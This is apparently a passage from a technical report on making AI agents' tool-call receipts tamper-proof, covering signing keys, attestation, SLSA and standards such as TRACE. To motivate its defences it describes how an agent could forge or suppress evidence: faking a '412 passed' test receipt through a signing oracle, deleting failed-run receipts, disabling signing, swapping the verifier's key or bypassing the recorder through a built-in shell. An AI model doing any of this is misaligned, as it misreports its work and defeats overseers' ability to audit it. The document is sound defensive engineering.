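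### How old the check on the runtime is

A customer may also have an attestation that the operator's machine was running the genuine runtime, but this can be out of date too. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) says that most current systems check the software once, usually when the machine starts. If a runtime passes the check at 06:00 and an intruder alters it at noon, the altered runtime can still sign the test run at 14:02 with the same key.

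The framework, a public draft led by the American non-profit MITRE, adds repeated checks of the running system, with a recommended interval of 60 seconds. A customer should also be able to request an immediate check, and can send a nonce with a status query so that nobody can answer with an old result.

Each published result has a number one higher than the last, and the customer's software rejects any number it has already passed. The draft calls these numbers epoch IDs, but each machine has its own counter, unlike the shared identifiers in RFC 9334. If a machine stops reporting for twice the interval, the system treats this as a failure. After a restart, the counter begins again, and the machine must pass a full new check before anyone trusts it.

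In the earlier example, the 412 tests ran from 14:02:11 to 14:03:57. If the checks run at the start of each minute, a cautious verifier would require the machine to pass at 14:02, 14:03 and 14:04 before accepting the receipt. The launch check alone would leave about eight hours unexamined. With the repeated checks, the longest gap is one minute, though an intruder could still alter the runtime at 14:03:10 and restore it at 14:03:50.

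Checking more often does not help with changes that the checks can't detect. Spina and colleagues warn that hashing the kernel's main tables misses some methods of redirecting its functions, and that file checks may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while it runs. In a runtime written in Python, for example, an altered script could go unnoticed even if the last check ran seconds earlier.

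## How is the signing key kept out of the agent's reach?

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that generates a private key, keeps it inside, and signs the bytes that authorised programs send to it. An operator who connects one to the runtime can truthfully claim that the agent cannot hold the key. But suppose the shell in which the agent runs its commands can also reach the module, perhaps because a script there uses it to sign software releases. The agent can then write a receipt by hand:

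```
tool         shell
input_hash   (the hash of "make test")
output_hash  (the hash of "412 passed, 0 failed")
executed     true
exit_status  0
```

The agent adds the remaining fields, puts the usual label in front, and sends the bytes to the module. The module returns a valid signature even though no test has run, and the key never leaves the device.

The module is acting as a signing oracle, signing messages the agent chooses, even though the signature scheme is sound. A scheme is secure if an attacker who can get signatures on any messages it chooses still can't forge a signature on any other message. That guarantee doesn't cover this message, because the agent submitted it for signing.

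"Cannot hold the key" is therefore too weak a requirement. The agent must also be unable to have the key used on data of its choosing, and that depends on which commands the signer accepts from it:

```
sign(bytes)       returns a signature on those bytes
run(tool, args)   runs the tool, returns its output and a receipt
```

The agent decides what the receipt contains when it calls `sign`, but when it calls `run` it chooses only what to run, and the signer records what happened. A hardware module is still useful behind a signer that accepts only `run`, because it stops a thief from copying the key.

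### Keys and credentials

The private signing key must not be in any environment that runs code the agent chose. An agent that reads the key can forge receipts for any job, on any machine, until verifiers stop accepting that key. If the agent can only use a signing oracle, it can no longer forge receipts once the operator closes the connection.

The agent's environment includes the tools that the agent can use to run its code. On most operating systems, a program that starts another program passes on its environment variables, the named settings in which operators often put passwords and keys. The proxy in epistemic-guard starts the MCP servers, so by default it would pass them its signing key. Maxwell therefore made the proxy delete the variables that hold signing secrets before it starts a server. In his 40 test calls, no key reached a server's environment.

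The proxy can also read its key from a file that only its own user account may open. But operating systems normally grant file access by account, so any other program running under that account can open the file too. If the machine also runs untrusted code, Maxwell advises running the proxy under a dedicated account or in a container. This is especially important for a coding agent. If an MCP server offers a shell, the proxy starts that server and the server starts the agent's commands, all under the proxy's account unless the operator arranges otherwise.

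Many operators keep their keys in a cloud service, which signs for any program that presents the right credential, such as an access token. An agent that finds the token can get data of its choice signed without holding the key, so the operator has to protect the token as carefully as the key. Some cloud platforms also grant permissions to a whole machine, which may let every program on it request signatures.

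The one rule in *Signing model*, the documentation for a small project called SBO3L, is that "the agent never signs". A separate background program signs each policy decision and passes the signature to the agent. One version of the signer creates a new key at every start and keeps it only in memory, so there is no key file to steal. After each restart, verifiers need the new public key as well as all the old ones.

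### The precedent in software builds

Software build platforms had this problem before agents did. A build platform takes a customer's source code, runs the customer's build steps, and publishes the package with provenance, a signed statement of how the package was made. The build steps can contain any code, so the platform has to keep them away from the signing key. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, treats the customer as untrusted and requires the control plane, a protected part of the platform, to produce the provenance. In an agent system, the agent corresponds to the customer and the runtime to the control plane.

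SLSA's *Build*, a summary of the rules, ranks builds by how hard it is to forge their provenance:

| Build level | What the platform must do | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, signed or not | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Generate and sign the provenance on a hosted platform | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing secret away from the build steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

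Level 3 is the highest level in version 1.2, which is current as of mid-2026. Two of its rules apply almost unchanged to receipts. The environment that runs the customer's build steps must have no access to the signing secret, and the control plane must generate or verify every field so that the build steps cannot insert or alter anything. Together, these requirements rule out a stolen key and a signing oracle.

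SLSA makes an exception for the names and hashes of the finished files, which the build steps may supply. This does little harm in a build, because steps that can run any code could copy any file into the output anyway. It would be a bad rule for receipts, because an agent that supplies the output hash could replace it with the hash of a better log when the operator's protected tests print "397 passed, 15 failed". The runtime therefore has to capture the output and hash it itself.

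The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows that malicious code can get a valid signature even when the signing key stays safe. According to SignPath's *SLSA in Enterprise Environments*, the attackers compromised the build pipeline and inserted their code into a release before it was signed. The release therefore passed customers' signature checks.

A supplier can claim to follow SLSA without meeting the two rules. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, claims that most teams mean level 2 when they say "SLSA", and notes that signing moves outside the build job only at level 3. Levels 2 and 3 exclude builds on an individual's workstation, where many coding agents run.

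### Complete mediation

The idea of a small trusted component that supervises untrusted programs goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel of experts what research this would take. The panel's main worry was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs, and an agent with a shell has much the same access.

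The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A signer needs the same three properties as a reference monitor, although a reference monitor can refuse an action and a signer may only record it. The signer must be tamper-proof, because an agent that can tamper with it can forge receipts. It must have complete mediation, meaning that every action of the agent passes through it, because actions that bypass it leave no receipt. It must also be small enough to examine, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it records correctly.

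Anderson gives a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III, as an example of failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this check when it read or wrote data on a device for a program. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. Any program that is exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.

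Agent systems often have similar exemptions. Epistemic-guard's proxy handles every call to the MCP servers behind it, but it misses commands the agent runs in a built-in shell and pages it fetches with a built-in web tool. Maxwell claims complete mediation only for agents without such tools. That excludes most coding agents, unless the operator replaces the built-in shell with one behind the proxy.

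When an action bypasses the signer, the receipts are still true, but they no longer cover everything the agent did. An agent could delete a customer table through a direct database connection and then present valid receipts for the rest of its work. The operator can prevent this by giving the database password only to the runtime, so the agent can reach the table only through recorded calls. For web traffic, network rules can block every route out except the one through the signer.

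No receipt system on an ordinary computer really meets the third condition. The signer may be short, but it relies on the operating system, and the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code (though any one machine uses only part of them). Anderson also warns that attack tests can reveal flaws, but that a system's security remains unknown if the testers fail to break in. So the 40 calls without a leaked key are encouraging, but an operator can learn little from them about other ways of reaching the key.

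### What the agent must not be able to change

If an agent can alter the signer, the signer's receipts are no more trustworthy than the agent's own statements. The operator therefore has to protect the signer's code, the libraries it loads, and the program that installs its updates.

Settings matter as much as code, because they determine what the signer signs and whether it signs at all. For example, CNCF's *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026) announced version 1.18 of Dapr, open-source software for running applications across many machines. This version can sign the history of a workflow, a series of steps whose progress Dapr saves in a database. Dapr's *Workflow history signing* explains that this preview feature is off by default. Even when turned on, it silently does nothing unless the operator has enabled mutual TLS,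 a protocol for encrypted connections in which both sides prove their identity, because the signing key comes from mutual TLS.

An agent that could edit these settings could stop signing without causing an obvious error. Dapr limits the damage by refusing to load a signed workflow on a machine where signing is off, but a workflow that starts after the change would run without signatures.

An agent with write access to the receipt log cannot forge an entry without the key, but it can delete one, such as the receipt for a failed test run.

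The agent must also be unable to replace the file that holds the verifier's copy of the public key, a requirement that is easier to overlook. If the agent can substitute its own public key, the verifier will accept an invented log, even if the verifier ignores keys enclosed with receipts. Maxwell counts the permissions on this file as part of the trusted computing base. Pipelock, the MCP firewall, has a demonstration mode that signs with a temporary key and prints it during the run. According to its description on Glama, a directory of MCP software, the demonstration shows only that the receipts are consistent with each other, because the key isn't tied to a named identity.

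Anderson sets out permissions in a table of who may do what to each object. An operator could do the same for receipts:

| Object | Agent | Signer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key, or the credential for a service that holds it | No access | Use | No access |
| Signer's code and settings | Read at most | Read | Read |
| Receipt log | Read at most | Read and append | Read |
| Verifier's copy of the public key | Read at most | Read | Read and replace |

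Only the operator's administrators should be able to change the signer's code and settings.

### Separate keys, rotation and revocation

A key that signs receipts should sign nothing else. Suppose the runtime also uses the key to log in to other services. In many login protocols, the service sends a random number and the client signs it to prove its identity. If the agent controls one of these services, it can send the bytes of a false receipt instead of a random number, and the runtime will sign them. Labeling each signed message with its purpose prevents this, but only if every protocol that uses the key does so. With a separate key for receipts, the operator does not have to rely on those labels.

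In Dapr, a helper process called a sidecar runs next to each application and signs its history with the same key that it uses for encrypted connections. Diagrid, the company behind Dapr, presents this as an advantage because operators need no second identity system for their audit trail. The risk that a signature made for one purpose will be accepted for the other is probably small, because the current version of TLS puts its own fixed text in front of what it signs. However, Dapr's documented formula for signing the history includes no such label. A thief who copies the key can also both impersonate the application on the network and forge its history.

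Operators should also replace (rotate) keys regularly, or someone who steals a key unnoticed can forge receipts indefinitely. Maxwell's program can start a new log under a new key and link it to the previous log and that log's public key. Dapr stores a certificate for each signing key alongside the history, so older signatures remain valid when a restart brings a new key.

Those certificates depend on a root certificate, which lasts one year by default. If an operator replaces it with one based on a different root key, workflows signed under the old one fail verification. Dapr therefore recommends renewing certificates with the same root key. This keeps long workflows running, but it may leave one key in service for many years. Anyone who steals that key can issue certificates for their own signing keys.

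An operator has to revoke a stolen key, but somebody has to notice the theft first. SLSA recommends signing methods that make misuse easier to detect, such as publishing signatures in a transparency log, where an operator can look for receipts it never issued. It also suggests asking a platform's operator how often it rotates its keys, how it plans to respond if someone steals one, and how often it tests that plan. These are good questions for the operator of an agent runtime too.

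### When a check cannot be completed

A verifier has to treat any check it cannot complete as failed. Otherwise an agent could get past the verifier without forging anything. For example, the agent could overload the signer before a test run it expects to fail and blame the missing receipt on an outage, or submit a receipt with a key identifier the verifier cannot look up.

The runtime needs a similar rule for calls it is about to make. If the signer is down, the runtime can reasonably run the tests and report the result as unsigned, since the developer can repeat them later. But it should probably refuse to send a payment, because the operator can't repeat a payment just to get a receipt.

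Dapr checks the whole chain of signatures every time it loads a workflow. Diagrid contrasts this with a nightly scan, which might find tampering only after the workflow had acted on the false data. If Dapr finds altered events in a running workflow, it stops the workflow and marks it as failed, but keeps the altered history for investigators. It reports mismatched signing settings as a different error, so an administrator who switches signing off by mistake does not trigger a tampering investigation.

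The failure mark is unsigned, and Dapr skips the signature check on workflows that carry it, so a reader should treat everything in such a history as unverified. Strict checking also rejects some genuine records, including those of workflows that outlast their root certificate.

SLSA applies the same principle to build parameters that a verifier doesn't recognise. It advises verifiers to reject provenance that contains them, because an attacker could use one to change what the build does.

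### Why a shared key lets every verifier forge

The precautions so far protect the signer's copy of the key. If the runtime uses a message authentication code (MAC), every verifier also has a copy.

A verifier checks a tag by recomputing it with the runtime's key, so it can also make a valid tag for a false receipt. With one runtime and ten verifiers, eleven parties can forge receipts, and an intruder needs to break into only one of them.

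An operator can share a different key with each verifier and compute a separate tag for each, so that one verifier can't forge a receipt that another would accept. An auditor still needs a signature to establish who made a receipt.

MCP Tool Shop's *Receipts & signing* documents a tool called prism that ran into this limit. Prism signed its verdicts with HMAC up to version 0.3, then switched to Ed25519 by default in version 0.4 so that other tools could check a verdict without prism's secret. However, the example command in the documentation saves the private key in the user's home folder, where an agent running under that user's account could normally read it. Switching to Ed25519 reduces the number of parties that hold the key, but the operator still has to protect the remaining copy.

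A MAC is enough for a system such as NABAOS, which checks its own receipts, but receipts that go to other companies need signatures. The Internet-Draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) lists as a design goal that anyone with the issuer's public key can check a receipt offline. Signatures are also necessary if the agent itself has to check receipts, such as those from another company's agent, because an agent with the MAC key could forge them.

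### Where to keep the key

Waldrep, in *Mediator Receipts*, recommends asking every supplier of signed receipts where the key is and how that place relates to the agent's process. Waldrep, who develops Pipelock, distinguishes a key inside the agent's process, a key elsewhere in the operator's systems, and a key with an outside party. Protected hardware adds further possibilities:

| Where the key is | Agent that runs its own programs | Intruder with full control of the operator's machine | Dishonest operator |
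|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Can forge | Can forge | Can forge |
| In a separate process of the same operator | Cannot forge if the separation holds | Can forge | Can forge |
| In a hardware security module used by that process | Cannot forge if the separation holds | Can forge while in control, but cannot copy the key | Can forge |
| In a trusted execution environment, together with the signer | Cannot forge if the signer accepts no agent-written records | Cannot alter the signer, but may feed it false data | Cannot alter the signer unnoticed, but may feed it false data |
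| With an outside party that handles the call itself | Cannot forge | Cannot forge | Cannot forge without that party's help |

A signer inside the agent's process can still catch honest mistakes, because a model that misreports a test result by mistake won't try to get the signing key. Maxwell offers a library for this purpose. The arrangement fails when the agent tries to forge records, for example because hostile text on a web page has taken control of it. Waldrep points out that such an agent could sign a receipt that records a request as denied when the system had granted it.

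Pipelock runs as a separate process between the agent and the services it calls, and it signs receipts with its own key. Waldrep warns that if the operator runs Pipelock under the agent's own user account, the key is no safer than it would be inside the agent. The operator has to run Pipelock under a different account, on a different machine, or in a separate Kubernetes pod (a group of containers that run together) with its own network rules.

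Signing outside the agent's process means more work, because all traffic has to pass through an extra component that needs its own keys and maintenance. Waldrep considers a signer inside the process sufficient for internal debugging logs. According to the description on Glama, the operator holds Pipelock's key, so a receipt does not prove that the operator is honest.

Epistemic-guard's proxy has the same strengths if it runs under its own account, but it handles only MCP servers that run as local programs and exchange messages with it directly. For a server on the internet, Maxwell says the operator can either add a local program that relays the messages or record the calls inside the agent's process, though the second option gives up the separation from the agent.

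Dapr's sidecar is also a separate process, but it usually runs in the same pod as the application, which is less separation than Waldrep recommends. Techzine quotes Yaron Schneider, a co-founder of Diagrid, on the need to prove what happened "in a way that's tamper-proof". Dapr's documentation describes a narrower guarantee, that signing reveals whether anyone has changed, reordered or removed events after Dapr wrote them.

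Application code carries out each step of a workflow and reports the result. If the agent can alter that code, it can report "412 passed, 0 failed" for tests that never ran, and the sidecar will sign the report. Dapr discards results for steps not scheduled in the signed history, which stops an intruder with database access from inserting results for invented steps. This check would not catch the agent's false report, because Dapr did schedule that step.

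An operator could fix this by running the tests in a second application that the agent cannot alter. The second application's sidecar would sign the result with its own key. Before accepting the result, the first sidecar would check that signature, the step the result belongs to, and a hash of the input and output.

A hardware security module prevents an intruder from taking the key and using it later, but it cannot distinguish the intruder's requests from the genuine runtime's, so it signs both. A trusted execution environment runs the signing program in protected memory next to the key and lets an outsider check which program is there. But if the tests run outside the protected area and the signer receives only a message with the result, an intruder can change the message before it reaches the signer.

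An outside party can hold the key without having seen the event it signs for. SignPath, for example, sells a signing service for software builds and keeps the key on its own systems, where the customer's build steps cannot reach it. It takes the contents of the provenance from a build system it trusts, so an attacker who controls that system could still get false provenance signed. An agent operator could hire such a service too. If the service signed whatever receipts the operator sent, the agent might no longer be able to forge them, but the operator still could.

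## How can an outsider check which software held the key?

Suppose a customer of the company that runs the coding agent receives the receipt for the 412 tests. The signature verifies against the company's published key, and the receipt gives the runtime's version as 4.2.1. But any program with the private key could have written that number. The company could have loaded the key into an altered runtime that changes "397 passed, 15 failed" to "412 passed, 0 failed", or into a short script that runs no tests. The customer would see the same receipt in either case.

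The customer needs evidence about the program from something the operator does not control, and some processors can provide it. They run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and sign a statement about what they loaded there. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such platforms, which differ in how much software they protect. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An operator can move an existing runtime into a protected virtual machine with few changes, but the customer must then also trust the operating system inside it.

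### From launch to a verified receipt

The details vary between platforms, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. **Launch.** The operator starts a protected environment and loads the runtime's image, a file with the runtime and everything it needs to run.
2. **Measurement.** The platform hashes the image as it loads. This hash is called the measurement, and changing one line of the runtime changes it.
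3. **Key generation.** The runtime generates a key pair inside the environment. The private key stays in protected memory, so the operator never has a copy to give to another program.
4. **Binding.** The customer sends a nonce. The runtime hashes its public key together with the nonce and asks the platform for a signed statement that includes the result.
5. **Signing.** The platform signs the measurement and the hash with its own attestation key, which the software in the environment cannot read.

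```
d = SHA-256( label ‖ pk ‖ nonce )
σ = Sign( platform's key, measurement ‖ platform version ‖ d )
```

The customer then checks that the certificate for the platform's key leads back to the vendor's root certificate, that the platform version has no known serious flaw, that the measurement matches the expected one, and that *d* is the hash of the right public key and nonce. If all four checks pass, the customer can treat *pk* as the key of that exact runtime and check its receipts in the usual way.

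The binding in step 4 is easy to leave out. If the statement contained only the measurement, the operator could run the genuine runtime on one machine to get a valid statement, then sign receipts on another machine with a key held by an altered program. The customer would have a valid attestation and a valid signature with nothing to connect them. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues warn about a related attack, in which an attacker gets someone to vouch for a key that the attacker controls.

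If the runtime image includes a function for importing a key, the operator can import one, keep a copy, and use it to forge receipts, even though the measurement is correct. Anyone who reviews the runtime's code should look for such a function first.

### Where the expected measurement comes from

The customer can't rely on the operator for the expected measurement, since the operator is the party under suspicion. If the runtime is open source, the customer can build the image and hash it. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always gives the same bytes. Even a build date inside a file will change the hash. Most customers will probably get the measurement from the runtime's developer instead, and they then have to trust the developer and its build platform.

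A measurement made at launch also leaves out anything the runtime reads later, such as settings, policies and plug-ins. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* documents one way to include some of them. cMCP is a gateway that checks each of an agent's MCP tool calls against written rules and passes on those the rules allow. Before it accepts any calls, it hashes its installed code, rules and configuration, and on most supported platforms it puts the result into the data field of the hardware's statement. It repeats this whenever it reloads the rules.

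In that arrangement, software inside the environment computes the second hash, so the customer has to trust that software. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, and that program measures the operating system's kernel before handing control to it. No layer may alter what the previous layer recorded about it. A customer relying on the runtime's measurement must check every layer under it, because an altered kernel could report any hash for the runtime.

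Tools that an agent acquires while working are harder to cover. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a certificate for generating code and running unit tests, which then adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. The agent program's measurement stays the same because the program hasn't changed. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete tool list in the agent's certificate and refusing access whenever the current list's hash differs. The list includes a hash of the code for each open-source tool, but for a closed-source tool it can include only the published name, version and interface, so the supplier could change the code without changing the list's hash.

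### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334 names the participants in remote attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make decisions such as whether to accept a receipt. "Attestation verifier" is a safer name for the verifier, because it assesses a machine and not a receipt. The chip manufacturer usually vouches for the attestation keys, and the runtime's developer usually supplies the expected measurements.

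The verdict can reach the customer in two ways, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport and a background check. In the passport model, the operator's machine gets a signed verdict from the attestation verifier and shows it to every customer. This suits an operator with thousands of customers, and each customer needs to trust only the key that signs the verdicts, whatever chip the operator uses. But the verdict can be out of date when a customer sees it. In the background-check model, the customer receives the raw evidence and sends it to the attestation verifier for a verdict. Customers can also run the attestation verifier themselves to avoid depending on an intermediary, but they then have to keep their own lists of vendor certificates and acceptable measurements.

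Birkholz and colleagues also divide the attester into a target environment and an attesting environment that measures it. They require enough isolation between the two that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. An agent system needs this isolation twice, because the hardware attests the runtime and the runtime attests the agent's calls. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft in the IETF's archive, describes a plan to use the kind of evidence the RFC defines to show how a system recorded an agent's conversations.

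### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built and measured a working system of this kind in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's replies or tool calls and blocks unsafe ones. Someone who chats with a company's agent on Telegram can't see whether the advertised guardrail is running, and the company may not want to publish its prompts to let outsiders check.

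The system puts a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, into a protected environment. The platform measures the wrapper, and the developer's private agent is loaded afterwards as a secret input, so nobody outside learns how it works. For each user message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail, and obtains a signed statement on the reply *r*:

```
d = Hash( x, r )
σ = Sign( platform's key, measurement of the wrapper ‖ d )
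```

The user recomputes *d* from the message and the reply, and compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code. The platform produces a new signature for each reply, so the design has no long-lived receipt key to protect. The same construction would work for receipts, with the runtime as the wrapper, the tool call as *x* and the captured output as *r*.

Jin and colleagues tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated attacks by changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the statement in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should with correctly implemented cryptography.

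Generating replies took 38.0% longer inside the enclave than outside it on one dataset and 24.8% longer on another, and the guardrails took 28% to 30% longer. These percentages are rough because the times varied widely from reply to reply. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to generate and 5 to verify. That delay is no trouble for a chatbot, but an agent that makes 1,000 short tool calls would wait more than a minute and a half if each call needed its own attestation. Attesting one key at the start and signing each receipt with it avoids the wait.

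The enclave needed a larger machine because the whole guardrail system, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in its memory. That machine costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, the enclave machine costs about $138, compared with $7.50 for the ordinary one. The difference would be smaller for a coding agent that already needs a large machine for its builds.

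Proof-of-Guardrail proves that a guardrail ran, and Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety. On their test data, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and the 46% it missed would still come with a valid attestation. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and craft replies that get past it. The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave at its provider, so the attested code fixes how the agent calls that service, but the user has to decide whether to trust it.

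### An attestation service that the agent can call

In the Telegram demonstration, an attestation server inside the enclave accepts any text, gets the platform's signature on it, and returns the result. Jin and colleagues gave the agent access to this server as a "skill" so that it could offer attestations by itself when a user asks a high-stakes question. This setup matters for receipts because, unlike in the main design, the agent decides when to call the server and writes the text to be signed.

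So nothing keeps this agent from requesting attestations, and the server is a signing oracle. This does limited damage to the claim that Jin and colleagues want to prove, because the agent can reach a language model only through a local proxy that applies the guardrail to all traffic, including tool calls. The text for the attestation server is part of a tool call, so the guardrail has examined it. But if the agent sends "412 passed, 0 failed", the guardrail will find nothing unsafe in it, and the platform will sign it.

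The demonstration also leaves the user's message out of the signed data, so someone could present an attested "Yes, that is fine" as the answer to a different question. Because the reply is signed, a user could guard against this by asking the agent to repeat the question and a random number in its reply.

Because the agent writes the text once for the server and again for the user, the two versions can differ. In Jin and colleagues' example conversation, a user asks about putting $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The visible reply begins with "No" and continues "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "Do not put the whole". Editing for print may explain the difference, but the agent also tells the user that the attestation holds the "exact response above", which can be checked only by hashing the visible reply. The model itself wrote the line "tee_verified: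 true" in the same message. The proxy provides the full signed statement, which the model cannot alter, when the user types a special command.

An agent that can run programs inside the enclave could assemble a text in a script and send it directly to the attestation server, so that the guardrail never checks the finished text. Jin and colleagues warn that the measured program must not let the agent run arbitrary commands in the enclave, and suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the agent's developer. That restriction would suit an agent that gives financial advice on Telegram, but a coding agent has to run code that nobody has reviewed, so it needs some other way to separate that code from the attestation server.

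For receipts, the runtime should request every attestation itself, on values it captured, and no other program should be able to reach the platform's attestation function. The same restriction applies to an ordinary signing key.

### Where to run the agent's programs

If the test suite runs inside the protected environment, the operator can't tamper with its output, but code the agent wrote runs next to the signing key. If the tests run outside, the key is safe from the agent, but the operator can alter the output before it reaches the runtime. A company that reviews its own agent can run the tests outside, but a customer who suspects the company of tampering can't accept results produced that way.

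A system needs two protected environments to withstand both a dishonest agent and a dishonest operator, one for the runtime with its key and one for the agent's programs. The runtime would check the second environment's attestation before starting the tests, and accept output only over an encrypted connection that ends inside that environment. For a clean rerun, the second environment could start from the operator's stored image, and the customer could compare that image's measurement too.

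Current hardware makes it possible for an outsider to check which software held the key, but no standard product offers this. Forough and colleagues point out that protecting one component doesn't protect the rest of a pipeline, since memory services, tools and connections to graphics processors may lie outside that protection. They list attestation across several linked agents as an open problem, and found no widely established framework that combines the available parts into a complete system.

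### TRACE

The most prominent attempt at a common format is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). It appeared as a developer preview in June 2026, and in August the company OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects. The format mostly combines existing standards. AgenTrust's *TRACE* prints a sample record for a payments agent:

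| Part of the record | Sample content | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | The hardware's signed statement |
| `cnf` | A public key | The binding between key and environment |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, mode "enforce" | The software that loaded the rules |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash and a count of 3 calls | The gateway's record of the calls |
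| `build_provenance` | SLSA level 2 | The build platform |
| `appraisal` | "affirming" | An attestation verifier's verdict |
| `data_class` | "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
| `model` | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | See below |

One signature covers all of this, and the sample record does not separate observed values from asserted ones, which is the problem raised earlier. For example, Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. An operator who uses Claude over the internet therefore cannot hash them and would have to copy the hash from someone else.

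cMCP, the gateway mentioned above, is the reference implementation of TRACE. The agent runs outside it and sends its tool calls to it, so the agent has no access to the attestation function. The entries in its transcript give the tool's name, the class of data and the decision under the rules. A verifier could learn from them that the gateway allowed a shell command, but not that the tests passed, because the documented entries have no exit status or output hash. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, writes that the evidence currently ends at the gateway and that covering the tool server's response is future work. For a hosted test service, the customer would still have to trust the reply.

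A verifier also has to check how the gateway was running. In "advisory" mode, cMCP logs a forbidden call but lets it proceed. In software mode, it signs records without any hardware evidence. It can also use a TPM, a chip that stores and signs measurements but doesn't shield the runtime's memory from the operator. AgenTrust rates the assurance from a TPM as medium. The automatic setting looks for Microsoft's confidential virtual machines first, and for a TPM before SEV-SNP or TDX, so on a machine that has a TPM and either of those two, it would apparently choose the TPM, which gives weaker evidence. An operator who wants the stronger evidence can name the platform in the settings. An attestation stays valid for 24 hours by default, while the MITRE-led draft recommends repeating checks every 60 seconds.

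AgenTrust still calls cMCP a developer preview and warns of breaking changes. According to Siddique, by late July its verifier had passed end-to-end tests on a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel one from Google's, but not yet on a TPM. The Linux Foundation reports almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems also download packages, often repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many organisations rely on the records.

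The sponsors have products to sell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes OPAQUE as a confidential computing vendor. Among the other contributors, AMD and Intel make the processors, and Microsoft rents them out. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that anyone may generate the evidence for free, but the authority that vouches for it at scale would be commercial, like the companies that issue certificates for websites. He concedes that such an authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that formats tend to change to suit their largest implementer. The Linux Foundation now provides neutral governance, which should help, though it had already worked with OPAQUE on the Confidential Computing Summit 2026, where TRACE appeared.

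In its announcement, OPAQUE (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for TRACE, arguing that a documented sandbox does not prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, but OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their restricted environment, and a gateway cannot record calls that bypass it.

### What the customer still has to trust

A measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is correct. If version 4.2.1 cuts off long outputs, the attestation will still correctly identify that version. The same limit applies to the rules in a TRACE record. Siddique notes that attestation does not establish that a policy is the right one. However, one competent auditor can review the source code for a given measurement, and every customer can then use that review by checking that an operator runs that version. When someone finds a flaw, customers can remove the measurement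 from their lists. Shared reviews work best for small runtimes, since nobody will review a complete operating system for one customer.

The customer also has to trust the vendor, because whoever controls the attestation keys can sign a false statement about any machine. The certificates for Nitro Enclaves lead to Amazon, which also owns the machines, and those for TDX and SEV-SNP lead to Intel and AMD. Some manufacturers generate attestation keys elsewhere and copy them onto the chip, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that the factory then has to protect every copy. Generating the key on the chip reduces this risk. Siddique writes that attestation narrows the set of trusted parties but "does not reduce that set to nobody". The customer still gains something, because a false receipt now requires a flaw in the product or help from a vendor with its reputation at stake.

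The most serious objection is that attestation is vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2025, researchers with physical access to fully patched AMD and Intel machines recovered attestation keys using inexpensive equipment. Siddique responds that attestation assumes the attacker is remote or a rogue administrator and does not possess the machine.

That assumption excludes the very operator the customer may suspect. An operator who owns the servers has physical access to them, and could use a recovered key to sign a false statement that the genuine runtime was running. An operator who rents machines from a large cloud company normally has no such access, so the customer should ask where the hardware is and who can open the case. The attestation verifier can then accept only particular devices in places it considers secure, instead of every device from a manufacturer, as Birkholz and colleagues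 describe. If those devices belong to a cloud company, the customer must trust that company too.

Side channels are a separate weakness that reveals information through timing or patterns of memory access, and the host can exploit some of them without opening the machine. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* concerns a research tool that traces memory access in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. AMD assessed the report's implications for its own products, and considers the techniques known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Programmers therefore have to write signing code whose memory access doesn't depend on the key.

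### Verifying the model without protected hardware

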